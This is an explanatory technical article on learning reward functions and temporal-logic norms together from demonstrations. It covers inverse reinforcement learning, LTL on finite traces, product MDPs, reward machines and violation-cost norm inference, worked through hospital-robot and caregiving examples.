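# Learning rewards and temporal logic norms together from demonstrations

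## Background: demonstrations, rewards and temporal logic

Apprenticeship learning is learning how to behave from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of an agent's states and actions. Most methods explain a demonstration by a reward function, which assigns a number to each step, and assume that the demonstrator was collecting as much reward as it could. A smaller body of work explains demonstrations by norms. A norm here is a formula that the demonstrator was trying to satisfy, written in temporal logic, a formal language for sequences of events. A few methods infer a reward function and norms together.

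Consider a robot that carries medicine to patients' rooms in a hospital. On every recorded visit, it arrives in the hall outside a room, drives to the nurses' desk, gets a nurse's permission, returns and enters. It does this even though the door is open and the detour takes time. The robot's goal is to deliver the medicine, preferably soon, and its rule is not to enter until a nurse gives permission.

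An explanation by reward alone has to assign value to the trip to the desk itself. An explanation by norms alone might be "enter eventually, and not before permission", which fits the recordings but leaves out how much a delay matters. Using both, an observer can attribute the delivery to the reward and the detour to the norm. The choice of explanation affects what the robot should be expected to do if the hospital moves the desk to another floor. A robot that visits the desk for a fixed bonus will stop going if the desk is far enough away, while a robot that treats permission as a rule will keep going.

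### Explaining behavior by a reward

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of the robot's world with a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state. A policy gives the probability of each action, and is stationary if those probabilities depend only on the current state.

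A trajectory is any sequence of states and actions that the MDP allows. Its discounted return is the sum Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ), where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

The hospital can be modelled with three states: *hall*, *desk* and *room*. In the hall, the robot can *ask* or *enter*. With probability 0.8, asking gets the robot permission and moves it to the desk; otherwise no nurse answers and it spends that step in the hall. From the desk it can only *return* to the hall, and once in the room it stays there. Suppose that entering the room gives a reward of 10, everything else gives 0, and γ is 0.9. Entering at once has a return of 10. Asking first has an expected return V that solves V = 0.9 × (0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × V), which gives about 7.9. A robot that maximized only this reward would therefore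 enter without asking.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses this calculation. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) defines IRL as taking a set of demonstrations and an MDP without its reward function, and returning a reward function under which the demonstrations are close to optimal. It defines norm inference as taking the same input and returning a formula such that the demonstrations resemble the behavior of an agent trying to satisfy it. The paper compares the two as competing approaches, so neither learns a reward and a norm together.

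Many rewards fit the same demonstrations, a difficulty known since the start of IRL. A constant reward makes every behavior optimal, including the demonstrator's, and multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change which policies are optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists both problems and adds that the observed behavior may contain too little information to distinguish two quite different rewards.

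A widely used response is to model how likely a demonstrator is to produce each trajectory, mistakes included. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the probability distribution over trajectories that matches the demonstrations on chosen features and otherwise expresses no preference. In that distribution the probability of a trajectory τ is proportional to the exponential of its return. With discounting and random transitions written out, the likelihood is

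Pr(τ) = (1/Z) · exp( Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ) · ∏ₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. IRL then becomes a search for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. In the hospital, going straight in has return 10. Asking successfully at the first attempt, returning and entering has return 8.1 and carries a transition factor of 0.8, so the formula makes direct entry about eight times as probable. A dozen recordings that all contain the detour are strong evidence against this reward as the whole explanation. They also count against a constant reward, which gives the robot no reason to prefer the detour every time.

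Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using a reward based on features such as road type, speed and turns. On trips held back from training, the model's most likely route shared on average 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that picks the fastest route.

The formula is exact when transitions are deterministic and approximate when they are random. Ziebart and colleagues justify the approximation by assuming that the randomness has little effect on behavior. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, object that it tacitly treats the demonstrator as short-sighted. In a common alternative, the demonstrator picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of the action's long-run value, which counts everything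 that may follow.

Even this more careful model does not determine a unique reward. For any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, we can add Φ(s) to the reward in state s and subtract γ times the expected value of Φ in the next state. Along a trajectory, the additions and subtractions cancel except for a term fixed by the starting state, so the policy stays the same. In the hospital, setting Φ to 5 at the desk and 0 elsewhere produces a reward table in which asking has a reward of −3.6 and leaving the desk has a reward of 5. Someone reading that table might conclude that the robot avoids asking, though its behavior has not changed.

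*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) restates, with a short proof, the older result that such a potential is the only ambiguity left for this kind of demonstrator. Cao and colleagues reach the same conclusion by counting. With n states and k actions, the reward has n × k unknown numbers and a policy supplies n × (k − 1) independent ones, so n remain free.

Demonstrations from a strictly optimal agent are even less informative, because they reveal which actions are best but not by how much. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work this out in detail in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. More data of the same kind does not help, but Cao and colleagues prove that observing the same demonstrator under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, reveals its reward up to a constant.

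How much this ambiguity matters depends on the purpose. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an apprentice can perform nearly as well as the expert without recovering the expert's reward. But the ambiguity is an obstacle for an observer who wants the reward as an explanation, or who wants to predict behavior after the desk has moved.

### Linear temporal logic

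Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a logic for statements about sequences. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for specifying computer programs. Its smallest parts are propositions, basic facts that are true or false in each state, such as "the robot is inside". The usual connectives (not, and, or, if–then) combine them, and four operators add time:

- **X p** (next): at the next step, p. "The light turns green next."
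- **G p** (always): p now and at every later step. "The medicine cabinet stays locked."
- **F p** (eventually): p now or at some later step. "Sooner or later the parcel arrives."
- **p U q** (until): q comes at some point, and p holds at every step before that. "The guests stay seated until the host stands up."

The until formula p U q is true at step i if q is true at some step j, no earlier than i, and p is true at every step from i up to but not including j. Eventually and always follow from until, since F p is "true U p" and G p is "not F not p". Everyday rules often need a weaker version, written p W q, which is also true if q never comes and p holds forever. In the hospital, a robot that never gets permission and never enters satisfies "not inside W permission" but violates "not inside U permission", which requires somebody to grant permission eventually.

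Operators can be combined. For example, G (call → F answer) means that an answer follows every call, and G (open → X closed) means that the door is always closed one step after it is opened. *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, by De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, reproduces a catalogue of such patterns from business process modeling. One of them, "precedence", allows b only if a has happened before, which is the same form as the hospital rule.

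LTL is normally defined over infinite sequences, but every demonstration is finite. The definitions for finite sequences differ only in that they are bounded by the sequence's length. In the clause for until, the step j must come no later than the last step, and X p is false at the last step because nothing follows it. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) gives both versions clause by clause.

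This small change can completely alter what a formula means. De Giacomo and Vardi point out in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that G F p, which requires p to recur forever on an infinite sequence, requires only that p be true at the last step of a finite one. Some formulas that an infinite sequence can satisfy become unsatisfiable on finite ones. An example is a formula requiring that a "ping" occurs, that a "pong" follows every ping and a ping follows every pong, and that the two never coincide. No finite sequence can satisfy it, because another ping or pong would have to follow the last one.

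Many practical rules do not have this problem. De Giacomo and colleagues call a formula insensitive to infiniteness if its truth value stays the same when an "end" event repeats forever after the finite sequence, with all other propositions false. All but one of the patterns in their catalogue meet this condition, including precedence.

The distinction between finite and infinite readings also limits what a recording can establish. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) sorts the operators by the evidence they need. F and U require a witness after finitely many steps, while G and W hold unless a violation occurs after finitely many steps. On the infinite reading, a recording that ends before permission is given therefore neither confirms nor refutes "F permission", and no finite recording can prove a "G" formula. A learner has to adopt the finite reading or treat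 each demonstration as the beginning of a longer sequence. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) evaluates formulas on infinite sequences although its demonstrations are finite. It learns a formula and uses an MDP without rewards.

### From a formula to a product MDP

Whether the robot may enter depends on what happened earlier, and the states *hall*, *desk* and *room* carry no trace of that. An automaton supplies the missing history. It is a small machine that reads the propositions true at each step and moves between a finite number of states of its own. For "not inside W permission" three automaton states are enough:

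- *waiting*, where the automaton starts. It moves to *permitted* if permission is true, to *broken* if the robot is inside without permission, and otherwise stays put.
- *permitted*, which it never leaves.
- *broken*, which it never leaves either.

A finite sequence satisfies the formula if the automaton ends in *waiting* or *permitted*. For infinite sequences, the usual choice is a deterministic Rabin automaton, which accepts a sequence according to which states it visits infinitely often and which only finitely often. Here the automaton accepts if it never gets stuck in *broken*. The automaton for the stronger formula with U has the same states and moves, but only *permitted* counts as success.

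The product MDP runs the automaton alongside the original MDP. Each of its states is a pair (s, q) of a world state and an automaton state. Kasenberg and Scheutz give the transition rule: action a leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with probability P(s′ | s, a) if q′ is the automaton state that follows q after reading the propositions true in s′, and with probability zero otherwise. Permission is true at the desk and "inside" is true in the room, so the robot starts in (hall, waiting) and the product looks like this:

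| Product state | Action | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| (hall, waiting) | ask | (desk, permitted) with probability 0.8, (hall, waiting) with 0.2 |
| (hall, waiting) | enter | (room, broken) |
| (desk, permitted) | return | (hall, permitted) |
| (hall, permitted) | ask | (desk, permitted) with probability 0.8, (hall, permitted) with 0.2 |
| (hall, permitted) | enter | (room, permitted) |
| (room, permitted) | stay | (room, permitted) |
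| (room, broken) | stay | (room, broken) |

The robot can reach five of the nine possible pairs. The hall appears in two of them, which is the purpose of the construction. A stationary policy on the original three states must treat every visit to the hall alike. If it always asks, the robot never delivers; if it always enters, the robot breaks the norm; if it picks at random, the robot sometimes enters too early. On the product, "ask in (hall, waiting), enter in (hall, permitted)" is a stationary policy that delivers the medicine and keeps the norm. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) contains an example with the same structure, in which the right action changes after the first visit to a certain state. It also contains a proof that the best policy on the product translates back into a history-dependent policy on the original MDP.

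The same construction works for rewards that depend on history. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) attaches one automaton to each rewarded formula and proves that the enlarged MDP is equivalent to the original problem. *Do It for HER* (2026) uses the construction for LTL on finite sequences. In both, the automaton state records only the history the formula needs, so the model does not have to store whole trajectories.

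Product states are useful for combining rewards with norms because each contains a world state and an automaton state. The reward depends on the world state and the action, while the automaton state records the status of the norm. We can therefore calculate how much expected return is lost by obeying the norm. In the hospital example, the expected return falls from 10 to about 7.9. Violations can also be measured by degree, for instance with a violation cost, which is the discounted number of time steps that must be removed from a behavior for the rest to satisfy the formula.

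### What is given and what is learned

Methods that involve both a reward and norms differ in which of the two they take as input. Each can be given or not, which makes four cases, and the same demonstrations pose a different problem in each. The formula-only method of Kasenberg and Scheutz is not one of the four, because it neither takes a reward as input nor outputs one.

| | Norms given | Norms learned |
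|---|---|---|
| **Reward given** | Nothing to infer about the demonstrator's aims; the task is to plan behavior that earns reward and respects the norms. | Find the norms that account for reward the demonstrator passed up. |
| **Reward learned** | Find what the demonstrator was after, knowing which rules it followed on the way. | Find both at once, and decide which of them explains each piece of behavior. |

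## Why a reward alone may not be enough

*Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) argues that IRL by itself cannot train AI systems to behave as people wish, a use that Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark had proposed for it. Learning a better reward would be simpler than adding norms to one. If a robot waits for permission, the reasoning goes, something must make waiting worthwhile, and IRL should be able to find out what. The paper raises a mathematical objection, about norms that depend on the past, and a practical one, about what people can do with a learned reward.

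### A norm that no stationary policy can follow

The mathematical part rests on four premises:

1. Some norms depend on history. Whether an action complies with them depends on what happened before the current state.
2. Standard IRL returns a reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.
3. For every such reward, at least one stationary deterministic policy is optimal. This is a standard theorem about MDPs.
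4. In some MDPs, every stationary policy breaks the norms.

In an MDP of that kind, an apprentice that computes a stationary policy from the learned reward will break the norms, however good the demonstrations were. Arnold and colleagues give an example with three states:

| State | True propositions | Available actions |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | p | a₀ leads to s₁ |
| s₁ | q | a₁ leads to s₂, a₂ leads to s₀ |
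| s₂ | r and s | a₀ leads to s₁ |

There are two norms. Whenever p is true, q must be true at the next step and r at the step after that. Whenever s is true, q must be true at the next step and r must be false at the step after that. In LTL they are G(p → X(q ∧ X r)) and G(s → X(q ∧ X ¬r)).

An agent that starts in s₀ moves to s₁ and has to take a₁ there, because r must follow. This brings it to s₂, where s is true. It returns to s₁ and now has to take a₂, because r must not follow, which brings it back to s₀. The correct sequence of actions is a₀, a₁, a₀, a₂, repeated forever, so the correct action in s₁ alternates between a₁ and a₂.

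Arnold and colleagues put the failure rate of every stationary policy at 50%. That is right if the policy's choices are checked along the correct path, where the two situations alternate, but when the policy runs on its own, 50% is the lowest failure rate it can achieve. Suppose it takes a₁ in s₁ with probability x. If it took a₁ on its previous visit, the agent has come from s₂ and a₁ is now wrong; if it took a₂, the agent has come from s₀ and a₂ is now wrong. The policy therefore fails whenever it repeats its previous choice, so its long-run failure rate is x² + (1 − x)², which reaches its minimum of one half at x = ½. A policy that always takes a₁ is right on the first visit and wrong on every later one, and a policy that always takes a₂ is wrong every time.

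Some rewards, such as a constant one, make the alternating behavior optimal. But under any such reward, a₁ and a₂ must have the same long-run value in s₁, so taking either of them every time is optimal too. The reward is compatible with the demonstrations, but the apprentice cannot tell from it when to use which action.

The example is small and artificial, but the argument is sound. The agent needs only one bit of memory, recording whether it came from s₀ or s₂, to make the correct behavior stationary. The automaton for the two norms supplies that bit, as would any other device that remembered the previous state. An ordinary reward on the enlarged state space could then induce the correct behavior.

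### What people can do with a learned reward

The practical objection to a learned reward is that it is hard to inspect, hard to correct and of little use as a reason for an action. Arnold and colleagues start from how people judge one another's conduct, which is by asking about intentions, reasons, norms and what the person would have done in other circumstances. A robot in a queue might have to explain what it has learned standing in line to be, or that it wants a ticket, or that this is how a line works. Arnold and colleagues doubt that a record of inferred preferences can support all of these answers. They also point out that different behaviors can fulfil the same norm. For example, one carer may call a nurse to a person in pain while another holds the person's hand, and an observer who compares only their actions will see a contradiction.

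The paper's example of correction is a shop where an agent with 50 dollars can buy a trinket that costs 30 and is worth 60 to it, or steal it. The agent incurs a penalty of 100 if it is caught, and a penalty of 0.1 for each step in the shop. Ignoring the step penalty, buying yields 30 and stealing yields 60 minus 100 times the probability of being caught. Stealing is therefore better whenever that probability is below 30%, and an IRL apprentice that learns from such agents will learn to steal.

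A learner that infers norms from shoplifters will not find a norm against shoplifting either, so this part of the example does not favor norms over rewards. Arnold and colleagues concede that the problem affects all moral learning by observation. Their argument is that explicit norms can be repaired by adding a single sentence, "never be outside with an unpaid trinket." A designer could also repair the reward by adding a penalty for leaving without paying, but would have to work out its size. If the shop never caught anyone, the penalty would have to exceed the trinket's price or, for an agent that could not afford the trinket, its full value to that agent. A penalty large enough to prevent one theft may therefore be too small to prevent another.

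Arnold and colleagues add that demonstrations rarely cover everything. A robot should not have to see or try a stabbing to learn that stabbing is wrong, and a norm can forbid states that nobody has visited. But a reward built on features, like the one in the taxi model, also generalizes and has weights that people can read, so the difference is smaller than it seems. The stronger objection is that many rewards produce the same behavior, so a reward table can be easy to read and still mislead, as one did in the hospital.

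The paper does not test either rewards or formulas with human readers. As a remedy, it proposes a hybrid that keeps norms explicit and maximizes reward only within them.

### The caregiving experiment

Kasenberg and colleagues followed up the mathematical argument with a simulation. In it, a robot looks after an ailing person and should give care if and only if the person wants it. The person signals this preference only occasionally, and each signal stands until the next.

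The state consists of three propositions. *careGiven* is true if the robot gave care at the previous step, *consentGiven* is true if the person has just asked for care, and *consentWithdrawn* is true if the person has just declined it. Each signal comes with probability 0.1 at every step, and the two never coincide, which leaves six possible states. The robot has two actions, *care* and *nocare*. The norm is

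G( (consentGiven → ((X careGiven) U consentWithdrawn)) ∧ (consentWithdrawn → ((¬X careGiven) U consentGiven)) )

Once the person consents, the robot gives care at every step until the person withdraws consent. It then gives none until the person consents again. Each consent or withdrawal must eventually be followed by the opposite signal. This happens with probability one on an infinite sequence, but a short recording can easily end first.

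Kasenberg and colleagues ran 500 trials. In each, a planner that knew the norm produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps. An IRL algorithm from a standard software library inferred a reward from them, using each of the six states as a separate feature, and the resulting policy then ran for another 30 trajectories of 30 steps. In every trial, this policy chose the wrong action in 30% to 70% of time steps, either caring for the person without consent or failing to provide care when the person wanted it.

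Kasenberg and colleagues attribute the failure to missing memory, because the right action depends on the last signal and the state contains a signal only at the step when it occurs. But the state also contains *careGiven*, which records the robot's last action. This allows the policy "care after consent, stop after withdrawal, and otherwise repeat the last action". The policy is stationary on the six states, and it obeys the norm from the first signal onward because the robot's last action indicates which signal came last. This works because the robot's actions never fail in the simulation. If one did, the policy would repeat the mistake until the next signal. A reward of 1 for each action that agrees with this policy and 0 for every other action would make it the only optimal policy. Kasenberg and colleagues' definition of a reward function allows such a reward because it lets the reward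 depend on the action.

Another explanation for the failure is that the experiment used rewards that depend only on the state. In this world, the next state consists of the action just taken and a fresh random signal, regardless of the current state. With a state-only reward, caring therefore has the same advantage over not caring in all six states. The best policy is to always care or never care, unless the advantage is zero, in which case all policies are equally good. A robot that always cares is wrong whenever the person does not want care, which is about half the time, and the reported range centers on one half.

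The experiment therefore shows that a reward on states can be too limited to express a norm. It does not show that every memoryless reward fails here, and the three-state example remains better evidence for the argument. A fair test would use states that do not record the last action.

The comparison is also one-sided, because Kasenberg and colleagues did not try to recover the consent norm from the recordings. They write that norm inference could find it in principle but would take a long time because the formula is complex. The paper's only run of norm inference used a different world, a grid with a reward-driven demonstrator.

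### Adding the missing history to the state

A defender of IRL will answer that the state was badly chosen. IRL can learn the caregiving task if the state includes "the person currently consents", and the three-state task if it includes "came from s₀". Kasenberg and colleagues accept this but ask where the additional information would come from. They consider three possible sources and reply to each.

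Designers might include the relevant past events in the robot's state. One objection is that designers of a robot for open-ended social settings cannot foresee which past events a still unknown norm will refer to, and that knowing this is "virtually equivalent to knowing the norm". The first claim is plausible, but the second is too strong. A designer who stores the last consent signal, or whether permission was granted in the hospital, has not yet decided whether the robot should respect it, so inverse reinforcement learning would still have something to learn.

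The state might instead include everything that has happened, but then the robot would never be in the same state twice, and no observation would inform any later decision. Storing only the last few steps is a compromise, and in the three-state example a single step is enough. It works less well in the caregiving world, where ten steps of signals can take 3¹⁰ = 59,049 forms and contain no signal at all about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). Storing one well-chosen bit works better than storing the full history or the last few steps.

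Finally, a system might learn for itself what history to store. Kasenberg and colleagues reply that norm inference already does this, because the automaton stores exactly the history needed to evaluate the formula. They allow that other mechanisms, such as the hidden states of a recurrent neural network, could also do it, though people would find those hard to interpret. Their argument therefore applies to IRL with a fixed state, but not to rewards in general. Arnold and colleagues had used the term "moral splitting" for dividing one state into several according to morally relevant history, and had said that this would have to come from outside IRL. Whether it must is an algorithmic question that later work has tested.

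Norm inference can also be criticized for requiring foresight, because a formula can only mention propositions that somebody has defined. If the designers of the care robot had not thought of *consentWithdrawn*, no search over formulas would have found the norm. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that IRL depends on hand-chosen features in much the same way. They suggest that neural networks might extract propositions from sensor data, as some IRL methods do with features, though this would reduce interpretability to some extent.

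The two approaches are equal in that respect, but norm inference still requires less foresight from designers. They have to list only facts about the present, because the logic can combine those facts over time. Designers who use IRL with a fixed state also have to list the relevant facts about the past.

### Rewards that come with a memory

A reward with memory is usually represented as a reward machine. This is an automaton like the one for the hospital rule, but at every move it also outputs a reward that depends on its current state (called a node) and the proposition it reads. Its product with the MDP has an ordinary reward function.

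*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) presents a method for inferring reward machines from demonstrations. The method is given the MDP, the propositions, the number of nodes and the list of possible reward values. It learns how the nodes connect and which reward belongs to each move. The search starts from a random machine, changes a few entries at a time and tends to keep changes that make the demonstrations more probable. It also favors machines that rarely change node and mostly output zero.

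In one of Topper and colleagues' three grid worlds, the expert has to reach a charging station without touching lava. If it gets wet on the way, it has to dry off at a towel before it charges. A reward on grid cells cannot express this rule, because the rule depends on what happened earlier. An agent trained on the learned machine earned as much as the expert in this world, an average of 1.0 per episode. In a world where the task is to bring coffee to an office, the agent earned 0.68 and the expert 0.55. In a variant with weak and strong coffee, the agent earned 2.0 and the expert 1.37. The agent could beat the expert because Topper and colleagues had made the expert's behavior noisy. These scores show that the learned machines lead to good behavior, but a wrong machine might do so too. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) notes that the method is not guaranteed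 to identify the right one.

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, prove such a guarantee, though from richer input. Their learner receives the MDP, the propositions, an upper bound on the number of nodes and the exact probability of every action after every sequence of propositions up to some length. It works as follows:

1. Find pairs of histories after which the agent acts differently in the same state. The machine must be in different nodes after the two histories, since nothing else could explain the difference.
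2. Give all these pairs to a solver for logical constraints, and look for the smallest machine that keeps each pair apart.
3. Form the product of this machine with the MDP, and use ordinary IRL to find the rewards.

In the three-state example, the first step would show that the agent in s₁ prefers a₁ if it came from s₀ and a₂ if it came from s₂. The machine would have to distinguish these two cases, and the missing bit would be inferred from the behavior, without a designer having to anticipate it or a formula having to specify it.

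Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length |S| × u², where |S| is the number of states and u is the bound on the number of nodes, are long enough to recover a machine that produces the same behavior as the true one in that MDP. In a task of patrolling four rooms on a 16-cell grid, this length is 16 × 4² = 256 steps, but histories of length 6 were enough in practice. The solver found six machines, identical except for their node names. The journal version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), extends the results from exact probabilities to demonstrations and includes examples with a robotic arm and data from real mice.

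Another of their examples is more troubling for anyone who hopes to infer norms from a reward machine. A robot has to stack blocks in configuration a and then in configuration b, without passing through a forbidden configuration d. The true machine has four nodes. One represents success and outputs a reward of 1 forever, and another represents having passed through d and outputs 0 forever. In both nodes, the robot's actions no longer affect its reward, so it acts at random. Its later behavior therefore does not show whether it kept the rule or broke it. With four nodes allowed, the solver found more than 1,000 machines that fit. With three, it found one that fits equally well and has a single node for both outcomes. A reward machine needs to record only what changes later behavior, whereas an automaton for "never d" would keep the two outcomes separate because its purpose is to record violations.

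*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) answers the objection about hand-chosen propositions by dropping the assumption that the propositions are known. Its method takes as input only the states the agent passed through and how the agent acts after each such history, and it groups the states under labels while it builds the reward machine. In a 4 × 4 warehouse, a robot carries goods from a pickup point to a drop-off point and avoids a danger zone of four cells. The method gave the pickup point, the drop-off point and the danger zone one label each, and gave all remaining cells a fourth. It found 12 solutions, which differ only in names.

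However, the labels have no meaning of their own, so someone still has to look at the four cells and recognize a danger zone. The method also needs a lot of data. For the patrol task, histories of length 9 produced about 414 million pairs that the machine had to keep apart, while a version that chooses informative histories to ask about needed about 292,000. Shehab and colleagues describe the work as a foundation and not yet a practical system, since it assumes a small discrete world and exact knowledge of the agent's policy. They also point out that an agent may remember its progress on a task, or it may remember past observations because it cannot see everything at once. Behavior that depends on history is therefore not always a sign of a norm.

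"Non-Markovian IRL" can also refer to methods that learn no numerical reward. *LTL-Based Non-Markovian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Afzal, Gambhir and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that infers an unknown LTL formula from sequences that satisfy it and, where available, sequences that violate it. Satisfying the learned formula then serves as the reward signal. Among the formulas that fit, the method prefers short ones in which every part contributes. For instance, G(p ∨ q) scores well on a sequence in which p and q alternate and badly on one in which only p occurs. On 10 × 10 grids, policies computed from the learned formulas had an average error of 0.031 or 0.037, depending on the search method, compared with 0.112 for an older formula learner.

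The example sequences in that test came from random movement steered to satisfy the formula, so no demonstrator was weighing a norm against anything else. Afzal and colleagues' method is norm inference. Its formulas contain G and F but not X or U, so they cannot in general express precedence rules such as the hospital's.

The mathematical argument thus no longer rules out IRL that learns its own memory, at least in small worlds. A reward machine can also represent the hospital rule. It needs the nodes *waiting* and *permitted*, and it subtracts a penalty c from the 10 points for entering if the robot enters while the machine is in *waiting*. Asking first has an expected return of about 7.9, so a robot that maximizes this reward will ask whenever c is greater than about 2.1. If it always acts optimally, its recordings look the same for c = 3 and c = 30. If the hospital then moves the desk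 and the expected return from asking drops to 5, the robot enters without permission when c = 3, for a return of 7, but still asks when c = 30. The learned machine correctly includes a penalty for entering without permission, but the recordings do not determine its size, and the robot's behavior after the move depends on that size.

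## Inferring one norm from behavior

The size of the penalty c matters only because the hospital robot weighs the rule against a reward, so a learner that infers only a norm does not have to estimate c. Kasenberg and Scheutz published the best-known method of this kind in 2017. Its inputs are the states, actions and transition probabilities of an MDP with no reward function; a list of propositions with the states in which each is true; and a set of finite demonstrations. It outputs one or more LTL formulas. The method treats everything the demonstrator did as evidence about the formula, because it allows for no other motive.

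### Violation cost

To compare candidate formulas, the method needs a measure of how badly a behavior violates each one. The simplest measure is 0 if a trajectory satisfies the formula and 1 if it does not. But under "always p", a trajectory in which p fails once then gets the same score as one in which p never holds. When transitions are random, nearly every trajectory may eventually violate "always p", and then the measure no longer separates good behavior from bad.

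Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore use the violation cost, which counts the time steps that have to be left out. For an infinite trajectory τ and a formula φ, it is

Viol(τ, φ) = min Σₜ∈N γᵗ, over all sets N of time steps for which τ∖N satisfies φ

Here τ∖N is the trajectory without the steps in N. The discount factor γ keeps the sum finite and gives an early violation more weight than a late one.

If the norm is "always p", the discount factor γ is 0.9, and p is false only at steps 1 and 3 of a trajectory, then both steps must be removed to satisfy the norm. Removing any other step would only increase the violation cost, which is therefore 0.9¹ + 0.9³ = 0.9 + 0.729 = 1.629. The highest possible cost, from removing every step, is 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

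The measure grows with the time spent in violation, not with the number of separate offences. Suppose the hospital robot could leave the room again. If it entered without permission at step 1 and left after one step, its violation cost would be 0.9. If it stayed for ten steps, the cost would be about 5.9, although it broke the rule once in both cases.

Removing a step also makes the steps before and after it adjacent, which changes what "next" refers to. A door that stays open for two steps before it closes violates G (open → X closed), but the sequence satisfies the formula once one of the open steps is removed, so the violation incurs the penalty for removing one step.

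For "eventually" formulas, the violation cost is all-or-nothing rather than gradual as it is for "always" formulas. Removing steps can never make p occur, so a trajectory has zero violation cost under F p if p occurs at any point, however late, and the maximum if p never occurs.

The idea of skipping steps for a penalty came from earlier work in motion planning, which applied it to finite sequences in deterministic worlds. Kasenberg and Scheutz extended it to infinite sequences and random transitions, both in the paper on learning and in a companion paper on planning, *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017). In one of the companion paper's examples, a cleaning robot waits for a puddle to dry because vacuuming it would damage the robot. For three steps, the robot ignores its duty to keep the rooms clean, which adds up to a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801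 = 2.9701 at a discount factor of 0.99.

The companion paper concedes that discounting is debatable here, since it is not obvious why a later wrong should count for less. One alternative, the average cost per step over an infinite future, has the opposite defect, because any violation that ends after finitely many steps counts for nothing. Another is to look only a fixed number of steps ahead, which is short-sighted in much the same way as discounting.

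### Computing the cost on a product MDP

The definition applies to a single trajectory, whereas a policy in a random world can produce many. To find a policy's expected violation cost, Kasenberg and Scheutz extend the product MDP with a second choice at each step. Choosing *keep* moves the automaton as usual, while choosing *suspend* leaves it where it is regardless of the new state and adds a cost of 1. The suspended steps are the set N in the definition. A dummy state before the start allows step 0 to be suspended as well.

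The expected cost V(s, q) of following a policy π from world state s and automaton state q then comes from repeating this update until the values settle:

V(s, q) ← Σₐ π(a | s, q) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · min{ 1 + γV(s′, q), γV(s′, q′) }

where q′ is the automaton state that follows q after reading s′. The first term in the braces belongs to *suspend* and the second to *keep*. The sums average over the policy's actions and over the states that may result.

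From some product states, no continuation can satisfy the formula. The method fixes the cost of these states at the maximum, 1/(1 − γ). Otherwise *keep* would always be the lowest-cost choice, and every policy would have a cost of zero.

The example from above shows the update at work. The automaton for "always p" has a state *intact*, in which it starts, and a hopeless state *broken*, with a fixed cost of 10. Working backward from the last violation:

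| Next step | Cost of *suspend* | Cost of *keep* | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (p false) | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 1 |
| 2 (p true) | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 (p false) | 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 1.81 |
| 0 (p true) | 1 + 0.9 × 1.81 = 2.629 | 0.9 × 1.81 = 1.629 | 1.629 |

The last value agrees with the sum computed by hand.

The update makes two assumptions about the demonstrator. First, the minimum is inside the sum over s′, so the agent decides whether to count the step (the choice between *keep* and *suspend*) after it knows the new state, and doesn't have to guess whether its action will succeed. Second, the policy may depend on q, which assumes that the demonstrator knew the candidate formula and kept track of its status. Without this second assumption, the method could not infer that anyone was following a rule about the past.

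### Scoring what happened and what the demonstrator tried to do

A low violation cost is not enough to make a formula a good explanation, because every behavior satisfies a trivial formula such as "always true". Kasenberg and colleagues therefore prefer norms that are hard to satisfy by accident. Their method computes the violation cost of an agent that chooses uniformly at random among the available actions, and subtracts it from the demonstrator's. The more negative the difference, the better the formula distinguishes the demonstrator from the random agent. This choice of baseline matters when the demonstrator also seeks reward.

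Kasenberg and Scheutz propose two versions of the score. The state-based objective looks only at the states the demonstrator passed through:

1. Go through each recording step by step. For every automaton state that some series of *keep* and *suspend* choices can reach, note the lowest cost of reaching it.
2. To each of these costs, add the expected cost of acting at random from the end of the recording onward, and pick the lowest total.
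3. Sum the totals over all recordings, and subtract the cost of acting at random from the start, once for each recording.

With m recordings, the objective is Σᵢ Violₛ(τᵢ, φ) − m · Viol(random, φ), where Violₛ is the total from step 2.

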